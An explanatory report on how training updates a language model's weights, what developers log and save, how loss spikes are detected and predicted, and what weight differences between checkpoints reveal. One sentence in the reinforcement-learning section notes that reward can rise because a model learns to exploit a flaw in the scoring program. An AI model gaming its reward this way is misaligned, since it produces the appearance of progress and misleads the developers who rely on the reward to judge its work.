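# Parameter changes during neural network training: what researchers can observe and what stays opaque

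## How does training change a network's parameters?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training usually starts from random values and changes them a little at a time to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the outputs its developers want. Nobody chooses the final values. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the developers' position as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

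A network's parameters stay the same from one input to the next unless someone trains the network further. Its activations, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, vary with the input. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone changed slightly. An update is the change that one training step makes to the parameters.

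### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), an unusually open release from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379 billion parameters.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first set of parameters is the embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token. K2-Horizon's vocabulary has 250,624 tokens and each row has 6,144 numbers, so the table has about 1.5 billion parameters.

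The row for each input token then passes through a stack of layers (61 in this model). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of this stack that interpretability researchers still use. Every position in the text has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

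$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of the earlier position's value the head adds at the later position. In "marinated lamb", a head can carry information from "marinated" to "lamb". The pattern of matches is an activation that depends on the text, while the matrices are parameters and stay fixed while the network processes a text.

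The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each of those intermediate numbers corresponds to a unit called a neuron. Many recent models divide most of their MLPs into "experts" and use only a few for each token. In each such layer of the large K2-Horizon model, a small routing network selects 8 of 192 experts, and one further expert always runs. Processing a token therefore uses about 24 billion parameters outside the embedding and output tables.

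The output projection, another table of 1.5 billion parameters, comes after the last layer and converts the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of text. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. That is about 350,000 steps or somewhat more, since the early batches were smaller.

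The network processes the batch (the forward pass) and produces, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In Trott's example from *How a model got its weights*, "I like my coffee with cream and" is followed by "sugar". If the network gives "sugar" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. A network that spread its probability evenly over the K2-Horizon vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4. Training software averages these losses over the batch into a single number.

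The software then runs the backward pass. It works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Together these slopes form the gradient. This step is well understood and, apart from rounding, exact. When a network has billions of parameters, the work runs on many machines, each handling a share of the batch. The machines average their gradients before changing any parameters, so every copy of the network gets the same update.

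Last, the optimizer turns the gradient into an update. The plainest rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the gradient points uphill.

An example with one weight shows how an update works. Suppose the network's prediction is $wx$, with $w = 0.5$ and $x = 2$, and the target is 3. The prediction is 1, and the squared-error loss is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2(wx-3)x = 2 \times (-2) \times 2 = -8$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update is $+0.08$ and $w$ becomes 0.58. The new prediction is 1.16, and the loss falls to about 3.39. Multiplying the slope by the change in $w$ gives an estimated loss of 3.36. The estimate is slightly off because it follows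 the tangent line at $w = 0.5$, while the loss is a curve.

Large models rarely use the plain rule. The usual reference point is AdamW, which Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, sets out in full. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient squared:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2.$$

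*DeepSeek-V4* gives typical settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so that each new gradient makes up a tenth of the first average and a twentieth of the second. The update is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, a slight shrinking of each weight at every step. It is the "W" in the name, and it comes from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Developers had been adding a penalty for large weights to the loss instead. Under the plain rule that amounts to the same thing, but the older Adam optimizer rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, and so Loshchilov and Hutter took the shrinking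 out of the gradient altogether.

Because AdamW divides by the square root of $v$, the size of a weight's update depends more on how consistent its gradients are than on how large they are. On the first step of the toy example, this division gives $-8/8 = -1$, so $w$ moves by the learning rate, from 0.5 to 0.51 (0.5095 with a weight decay of 0.1). A gradient of $-0.008$ would have moved it almost as far. Over many steps, a weight with small but steady gradients can move a long way, while one with large gradients that keep changing sign hardly moves. The distance a weight has moved is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss depended on it.

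AdamW is also becoming less dominant. It adjusts each weight separately, although most weights belong to matrices. A newer optimizer, Muon, takes the running average of the gradient for a whole matrix and rebalances it so that the update acts about equally strongly in all of the matrix's directions. According to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Muon reached AdamW's final loss with roughly 52% of the computation at the billion-parameter scale. DeepSeek-AI trained most of the weights in its V4 models with Muon and kept AdamW for the embedding, the output projection and the normalization weights (which rescale activations between components). A few months later, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company used AdamW only for normalization weights and other parameters that do not form matrices.

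### When billions of weights move together

Each slope in the gradient measures how the loss would change if one parameter moved and all the others stayed fixed, but the optimizer then moves all of them together. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out this mismatch in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), in a passage that Machine Learning Mastery's *A Gentle Introduction to Batch Normalization for Deep Neural Networks* quotes.

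When a prediction depends on the product of two weights, the effect of changing one depends on the change to the other. Suppose the prediction is $abx$, with $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$, $x = 2$ and the target again 3. The slopes of the loss are $-8$ for $a$ and $-4$ for $b$. At a learning rate of 0.01, changing $a$ alone would raise the prediction by 0.16 and changing $b$ alone would raise it by 0.04. Changing both raises it by 0.2064, because the two changes also multiply each other. The extra 0.0064 is negligible, but at a learning rate of 0.5, adding the separate effects gives a prediction of 11, while the actual prediction is 27 and the loss rises from 4 to 576. A network with 61 layers has an enormous number of such products. This is one reason why learning rates are small (the peak for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model was 0.0002) and why it makes little sense to ask what one weight's change did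 by itself.

The V4 runs had roughly this kind of trouble. DeepSeek-AI reports repeated loss spikes, and rolling back to an earlier state only delayed the next one. The company's engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing network seemed to make worse. One remedy was to compute the routing with parameters from some steps earlier, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in sync. Another was to cap certain activations inside the MLPs. Both remedies worked, but the company says that why they worked is an open question, even though its engineers could inspect any parameter.

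### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers repeat the training step through several stages, and what changes between stages is mainly the data and the loss.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The network predicts the next token across trillions of tokens from sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected material, a stage developers call mid-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model in Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues' *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, these early stages took about 47 of 56 days.

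Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but switches to demonstrations, such as questions with good answers or records of a task done well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of predicting given text. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The order of these stages varies. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned separate specialists on demonstrations, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single model to match the specialists' output probabilities. The K2 Team first ran reinforcement learning on five copies of its largest model, then merged the copies by combining their parameters arithmetically, and finished by training on demonstrations. The merge took a few minutes and changed the parameters without a training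 step.

All these stages adjust the same parameters, and later training can undo some of what earlier training achieved. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, measured this forgetting in models of 1.2 billion parameters as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text after fine-tuning. The loss rose less when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, but the models with less forgetting did not score better on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

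### Values, behaviour and mechanism

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment of training. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints across six models, and the final one for the largest model takes up 758 gigabytes. Anyone with enough disk space can look up any weight in it.

In the one-weight network, someone who knows that $w = 0.58$ can say what the network will output for any input and how it computes that output, which is by one multiplication. In a large model, the parameter values, the input-output behaviour and the mechanism are three separate things to know. The input-output behaviour is what the model does when someone runs it, and researchers can only sample it. The mechanism is the series of internal steps by which the network computes its outputs.

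Researchers describe mechanisms in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the related behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as two attention heads in different layers, that carry out one identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues compare the search for circuits to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They did much of this for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs.

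Trott describes an experiment that shows how much work it takes to interpret parameter changes, even when the parameters of every checkpoint are public. Trott and a colleague studied when small open models begin to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' internal representations of such words with human judgments of how related the meanings are, and found that agreement emerged at around step 1,000. At about the same time, two attention heads in one layer of a 14-million-parameter model began attending more to the disambiguating word ("marinated"). The similar timing was only weak evidence that the heads contributed to the change, so the researchers disabled them at each checkpoint and compared the effect with that of disabling random heads. Disabling the two heads reduced performance more, but the drop was only partial,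 and it was smaller in larger models, where other heads seemed to do overlapping work. Trott is still wary of calling them disambiguation heads.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most researchers who study mechanisms examine what a finished model computes, when a science of these systems should also explain why training produced that computation and not another. They want researchers to treat a model as a snapshot of a process. Developers can save as many snapshots as their storage allows, each containing every parameter. The open question is how much researchers can learn about a model's behaviour and mechanism from these parameters and their changes from step to step.

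## What can be recorded while a large model trains?

During training, every parameter, gradient and activation is a number in some machine's memory, and the training software could save any of them. Developers mostly save summaries. The software logs a few statistics at each step and saves a checkpoint every few hundred or few thousand steps. Statistics take up little storage. For a small image classifier, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) report in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* that saving one statistic at each of 10,000 steps takes 39 kilobytes, while saving all the weights at each step takes 559 megabytes. The ratio is the number of weights in the classifier, about 14,700, and large language models have tens of millions of times as many weights.

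### The quantities in a training log

Developers watch the training loss, averaged over the current batch, most closely. It fluctuates from step to step because each batch contains different text, and its level depends on how predictable the text is. The K2 Team changed its data mixture after the first 210,000 steps of pretraining its largest model. According to *K2-Horizon*, the loss was averaging 0.88 before the change, averaged 1.10 over the first hundred steps on the new mixture, and was 0.98 when pretraining ended after 240,000 steps on that mixture. The two mixtures are not equally easy to predict, so the higher final loss does not mean that the model got worse. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A loss of 0.88 is a perplexity of about 2.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens.

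Developers also compute a held-out loss on a fixed set of text that the model never trains on. A change that lowers the training loss does not always lower the held-out loss. When the K2 Team halved the batch size in small test models, one model finished with a training loss 5.1% lower and a held-out loss 0.1% higher.

A disagreement between training and held-out losses helped Marin, a project that trains open models in public, find a fault in its data. Near step 190,000 of its 32-billion-parameter run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the data mixture had not changed. The held-out losses did not move, though they probably would have if something had damaged the model. The team suspected the formula that set the order of the training examples, which could put related examples close together. After the team restarted with a better shuffle, the shift did not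 return and the held-out losses were lower.

A norm condenses a long list of numbers into one. The gradient norm is

$$\|g_t\| = \sqrt{\sum_i g_{t,i}^2},$$

where the sum runs over all the parameters. The parameter norm $\|\theta_t\|$ and the update norm $\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$ use the same formula. In the earlier example with two weights, whose slopes were $-8$ and $-4$, the gradient norm is $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9. A norm measures size only. Two updates with the same norm can point in entirely different directions and do entirely different things to the network.

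Developers use the gradient norm to limit updates as well as to monitor them. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a cap. The K2 Team set the cap at 1.0, and the norm exceeded it on 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second. Because AdamW rescales the gradients, a large gradient norm does not always mean a large update, so it makes sense to log both.

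The parameter norm can show that a run has stalled. The K2 Team's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose learning rate was scheduled to fall gradually to zero. Once it fell below 1% of its peak, the parameter norm stopped changing. The team guessed that the updates had become too small to change the parameters at the number format's precision, and held the learning rate at 1% of its peak for the rest of pretraining. The same run's gradient norm peaked about halfway through and then declined, although it normally grows towards the end of training, and the team did not explain why.

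Developers also log statistics from inside the network, including the largest activations in each layer and often the largest attention logit. An attention logit is the score for how well a query matches a key, before the softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. When the logits become very large, a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, and a small change in the weights can switch it abruptly to another. In models with experts, developers also log each expert's load, which is the share of tokens the router sends to it. In the large K2-Horizon model, where each token goes to 8 of 192 experts, an even load would be about 4% of tokens per expert. Uneven load is a problem because an expert that receives almost no tokens learns almost nothing, while an overloaded expert slows down the machine it runs on.

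Reinforcement learning needs further entries, because the model now produces its own training text:

- The reward is the average score of the model's attempts.
- The entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ over all possible next tokens $v$, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. When it nears zero, the attempts at a task are almost identical and there is little to learn from comparing them.
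- The divergence from the starting model is usually the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$ over the model's own outputs $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the model before reinforcement learning. It measures how far the output probabilities have moved. The parameter norm does not.
- The mismatch between training and inference arises because fast inference software writes the attempts, while different software calculates the gradient. With identical parameters, the two can still give the same token slightly different probabilities, through rounding or because the router picks a different expert. The usual update formulas assume that they agree, so a widening gap can destabilise training.

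Entropy collapsed when the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to a late checkpoint of its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The team remedied this by alternating between mathematics and coding tasks. The reward is harder to interpret than the entropy because it also rises when a model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring program.

### Why developers do not keep every step

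A complete record of training is possible in principle. Take a model with 375 billion parameters and the AdamW optimizer. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the software needs a precise copy of each weight (4 bytes) and the optimizer's two running averages for it (4 bytes each). Many systems also keep a less precise copy of the weight for the forward and backward passes (2 bytes). That makes 14 bytes per parameter, and one full checkpoint takes

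$$375 \times 10^9 \times 14 \text{ bytes} = 5.25 \text{ terabytes}.$$

Saving a checkpoint at each of 500,000 steps would take about 2.6 million terabytes. That number of steps is realistic, since the largest K2-Horizon model went through about 507,000 in pretraining and mid-training. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the checkpoints would take.

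The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could go back to one after a failure. It later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. At 5.25 terabytes per checkpoint, keeping one every 250 steps for the whole illustrative run would take 10.5 petabytes, and keeping one every 5,000 steps would take 525 terabytes. The final model's download is only 758 gigabytes because it stores 2 bytes per parameter and leaves out the optimizer averages.

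Researchers could save storage by keeping only a few full checkpoints and the exact order of the data, then recomputing any missing steps on demand. On a large cluster this may work only approximately. Near the end of the first phase of pretraining, the loss of the K2 Team's largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the software went back to step 199,500 and tried again ten times. Six of the attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss jumped again, starting at points that ranged from step 199,538 to step 199,542. The replays were similar but not identical. Rounding is a likely reason, because the order in which a computer adds many numbers slightly affects the result.

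### Which training records are public

In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models built for studying training. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest from every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The early checkpoints are close together because networks change quickly at the start. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints, data and code for its Olmo models, and the K2 Team released the training history and data of K2-V2.

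The K2-Horizon release includes logs from 58 training runs along with its checkpoints. It also allows some unusually clean comparisons, because it has two pairs of models that differ greatly in size or design within each pair but trained on the same batches of text at every step of pretraining. The largest model, however, has only 68 public checkpoints, fewer than one for every 7,000 steps. It trained on some 250 billion tokens between consecutive checkpoints, and the logs are the only public evidence of what happened during those intervals.

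Marin publishes its logs while the runs are still going, including the failures. When the loss of its 32-billion-parameter model became unstable, some outsiders told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought it looked acceptable.

### Do the logs warn of a failing run?

The instability at Marin took the form of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. The K2 Team identifies spikes in its own runs by comparing each step's loss $y_t$ with the recent past:

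$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}.$$

$m_t$ is the median loss over a window covering the previous 1% of the run, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from that running median. The constant makes $z_t$ roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5.

Most loss spikes are harmless. In one case from the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected. In a much worse case, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team rolled back to an earlier checkpoint and discarded the training after it, which it did 40 times during that model's pretraining. The finished model's history therefore shows fewer spikes than the full run had. In the first phase, 184 of the 267 spikes occurred in training that the team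 later discarded.

Spikes can also occur later in training. In K2-V2, the great majority came in the first 40% of the run, but in most of the K2-Horizon runs only about half did. The team suspects this is because it lowered the learning rate throughout the K2-V2 run but held it at its peak in those K2-Horizon runs. In the one K2-Horizon model with a falling learning rate, 91% of the spikes came early.

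The K2 Team's automatic monitor responds to loss spikes only after they start. Every half hour it checks the recent losses, and it triggers a restart if ten consecutive steps are all above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2. Researchers hope to find a warning sign in the logs that appears before a spike, ideally early enough to prevent the damage.

Marin's engineers tried to do this in the middle of a run. Their model had many more spikes than their earlier 8-billion-parameter model, although it usually recovered fast. They noticed that spikes tended to follow steps with a large gradient norm, and that an unusually large update norm always came before the large gradient norm. So they lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400, and at about step 72,200 they began to clip any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. They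 also skipped updates that were too large. The spikes became milder but did not stop. The run got worse from around step 70,000, and by step 80,000 there were spikes that clipping could not prevent.

The team then tried to rescue the checkpoint from step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint stabilized the gradients for a few thousand steps, but then the spikes returned. Switching from AdamW to Muon also helped only briefly, and the loss was soon climbing. A change to the architecture called QK-Norm solved the problem. It rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the network compares them, so that attention logits cannot grow without limit. The engineers kept the existing weights and continued training. The loss was higher at first, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens and never spiked again.

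The Marin team concluded that the attention layers had caused the trouble. That is probably right, though the failed fixes were imperfect tests. The cap on updates was accidentally off for several thousand steps just before the worst instability, and the team had little time to tune Muon. The team also notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might have been enough. The engineers got the idea for the eventual fix, QK-Norm, from other developers' reports, not from their logs. They had decided against it at the outset because their 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it.

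If large gradients and updates had caused the spikes, clipping them should have worked better than it did. They may instead have been an early part of the spikes. The K2 Team's statistics fit this explanation. The team modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, allowing for how recently others had occurred. Each standard deviation of increase in the log gradient norm in the ten steps before multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of pretraining and 1.8 in the second. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps before did not measurably help predict spikes. The team does not count the rise in the last ten steps as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

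Ten steps leaves little time to act, and the signal is also weak. Spikes began on roughly one step in a thousand in the first phase. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds of a spike by about 3.6, but the chance would still be below half a percent.

Other researchers have looked for signs that appear earlier. In Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, the statistic depends on a layer's weights and its inputs together. Every weight matrix has one input direction that it amplifies most, its principal singular vector $u_1$. For each input $h_i$ in a batch, the spectral alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two:

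$$\text{SA}_i = \frac{\langle h_i, u_1\rangle}{\|h_i\|\,\|u_1\|}.$$

In a healthy layer, some inputs have positive values and others negative, so the layer treats different inputs differently. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the argument is that each update strengthens the matrix along $u_1$, which makes the activations and gradients grow until the loss explodes.

Qiu and colleagues provoked two such explosions. In a 12-layer GPT-2 model with a known numerical fault in its attention software, the loss exploded at around step 11,000. The average alignment in one layer had fallen below $-0.2$ by step 6,671, while the size of the layer's weights did not look abnormal until about step 8,000. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a learning rate deliberately set too high, the alignment reached about $-0.2$ by step 76 and the loss exploded around step 647. The alignment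 stayed near zero in stable runs of the same models.

The usual statistics did badly in comparison. The gradient norm of the failing GPT-2 layer fell from 0.08 to 0.01. The largest singular value of the weights was 7.5 in a healthy GPT-2 run but only about 2.5 when the Qwen model failed, so no single threshold would have worked for both.

The lead of several thousand steps is impressive, but it was found partly with hindsight. In both experiments, the researchers first identified the failing layer from the growth of its weights, then examined the alignment in that layer. Someone monitoring a new run would have to watch every layer without knowing which one would fail, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how often a healthy layer would raise a false alarm. Their theory covers simple networks without attention, and they acknowledge that there are other kinds of failure besides these two.

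Karlov and Kravatskiy did count false alarms when they tested whether a low value of their main statistic, computed from the loss log, warns of a spike. To compute the statistic, they treat short stretches of a log as points in space and estimate the dimension of the cloud the points form. If the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ of a point grows like $r^d$, the estimate is $d$. It is close to 1 for a repeating cycle and close to 4 for a sum of four unrelated oscillations. They ran the test on small transformers that learned addition modulo 97 (where 60 plus 50 makes 13), a task with only 9,409 possible sums. They defined a spike as a rise in loss of at least tenfold, and counted a warning if it came in the 500 steps before the spike.

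The dimension estimate predicted 22 of the 23 spikes in runs that were not used to set the thresholds. A far simpler measure predicted all 23, as did the lowest recent value of the loss, with a suitable threshold. The simpler measure compares the loss's step-to-step fluctuations with its overall variation, and a low value is the warning sign. The largest attention logit predicted only 4, though large logits are what QK-Norm prevents. The spikes in these small networks evidently have a different cause from Marin's, and a statistic that works for one kind of failure can miss another.

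Both the dimension estimate and the simpler measure raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. The test consisted of 16 runs of 8,000 steps, so there may have been as many as 31 false alarms for 23 real spikes. At the same rate, a pretraining run of 450,000 steps would have about 110, though it is unknown whether the rate would carry over. That many might be tolerable if a warning only led to an extra checkpoint, but would waste a lot of computation if each one led to a rollback. In another experiment, Karlov and Kravatskiy set a threshold using their classifier with 14,700 weights and applied it to ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million. The threshold detected every case where they froze most of the network's layers, but missed the cases where they removed weights or cut the learning rate.

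### Loss as a measure of progress

Companies with the most capable models rarely publish training statistics, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's pretraining-loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. For each of 13 models since GPT-3.5, the record gives one number, the average loss (OpenAI calls it log-perplexity) on a fixed, held-out sample of the company's own code, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki concedes that the figures help competitors, but wants developers to have a common measure for setting safety limits. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with the corresponding curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,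 welcomed OpenAI's post as rare openness from a closed company.

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, the decline should slow over time, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the one before.

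In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user gw (2026) offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI, the user suggested, had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The user treats this as the default explanation, which any alternative should have to improve on, but does not insist that it is true.

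OpenAI's early figures give it some support. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly as much as METR's first line falls over the entire period up to February 2026. So the slow average seems to combine one large early drop with a long stretch in which new base models improved little or unevenly. A rebound after such a stretch would look much like a lasting acceleration, at least for a while. Thirteen loss values are not enough to distinguish the two, because they do not show how much computation went into each model.

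Pretraining loss tracks broad progress. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that lower losses have come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But Lorica also notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss and very different capability scores, 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan stresses, pretraining loss excludes by design.

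Within pretraining, too, very different networks can have almost the same loss curve. The K2 Team trained four models on the same 22 trillion tokens, with between 3.8 and 36 billion parameters outside the embedding and output tables. Only one was a mixture-of-experts model. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided throughout training. Engineers can use the common curve to spot problems, because a run that leaves it probably has something wrong with it. But since such different networks share the curve, researchers can learn hardly anything from a normal-looking one about the mechanism inside a particular network. The loss is also an average over billions of predictions, so it can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears abruptly.

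More elaborate statistics can also change in the same way for different reasons. In Karlov and Kravatskiy's small classifier, the dimension estimated from the parameter-norm log fell both when they froze layers and when they removed half the weights. Freezing layers concentrated the updates in fewer directions, while removing weights spread them over more. The researchers could distinguish the two cases only with a separate measurement of the weights themselves.

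The training data for Marin's 32-billion-parameter run also accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and the loss did not reveal this. The engineers found out because the model scored strangely low on the benchmark, about 22 points below the weakest comparable model, but did reasonably well when they put the same questions in a different format. The leaked copies used that second format, and the model had apparently learned to assign low probability to the first.

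## Which weights changed, and what does that tell us?

Anyone with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other to get the weight difference $\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, which has one entry per parameter. Most published comparisons use the checkpoints from just before and just after fine-tuning, because developers release those far more often than intermediate ones.

### Measuring a weight difference

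The crudest measure is the share of the update's entries that are not zero, which shows how widely a change spread but not how large it was. To measure size, researchers compute the norm used in the training logs for one matrix or layer at a time. They often call the square of this norm the update's energy, because the energies of separate matrices add up to the total. A big matrix can have a lot of energy from many tiny changes, so the average per entry is also useful.

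Other measures treat the matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it amplifies different input directions, and its main singular directions are the ones with the largest factors. Training can change the factors, rotate the directions, or do both. If $\sigma(W)$ is the list of singular values and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are a main direction before and after training, then

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\|\sigma(W_1)-\sigma(W_0)\|}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|}, \qquad \cos\phi = |u_0\cdot u_1|,$$

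where $\phi$ is the angle of rotation. A small example shows why the choice of measure matters:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_A=\begin{pmatrix}3.3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_A$ and $W_B$ each differ from $W_0$ by 0.3 in one entry, so the number of changed entries and the norm of the change are the same for both. But $W_A$ has a drift of 9.5% and no rotation, while $W_B$ has a drift of 0.6% and the input direction it amplifies most has turned by about 6 degrees.

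### The claim that reinforcement learning changes few weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (May 2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The training had left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large model, 86% of the parameters were still unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

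Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers. The exception was the normalization weights, which hardly changed. The updates also had almost full rank, which means they acted in nearly as many independent directions as the matrices allow. This is less informative than it sounds, because changes scattered at random over a matrix would usually have full rank too.

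Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the parameters that had changed by the end of the first run. The retrained model scored as well as the first trained model or better, and 94% of its weights matched with one training algorithm and 90.5% with another. Updating those parameters alone was therefore enough to reproduce the result. From checkpoints saved partway through a run, the researchers also concluded that 72% of the parameters had never received an update, 8% had changed and then returned to their starting values, and 20% had changed and stayed different.

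The researchers attributed these results mainly to the training data. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own attempts, so learning from them requires little change. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a form of preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. This suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the kind of training.

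### What rounding hides

All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and only seven for the remaining digits, which allows 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are

$$\frac{1/64}{128} \approx 0.000122$$

apart. Software rounds to the nearest value, so a change of less than about 0.000061 disappears. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and AdamW's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate. The weight therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes at all, and then it jumps by 0.000122.

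Most training systems keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart. Small updates add up in this copy until they change the rounded bfloat16 value. Until then, someone who has only the bfloat16 checkpoints cannot distinguish a weight that has moved 19 steps from one that has not moved.

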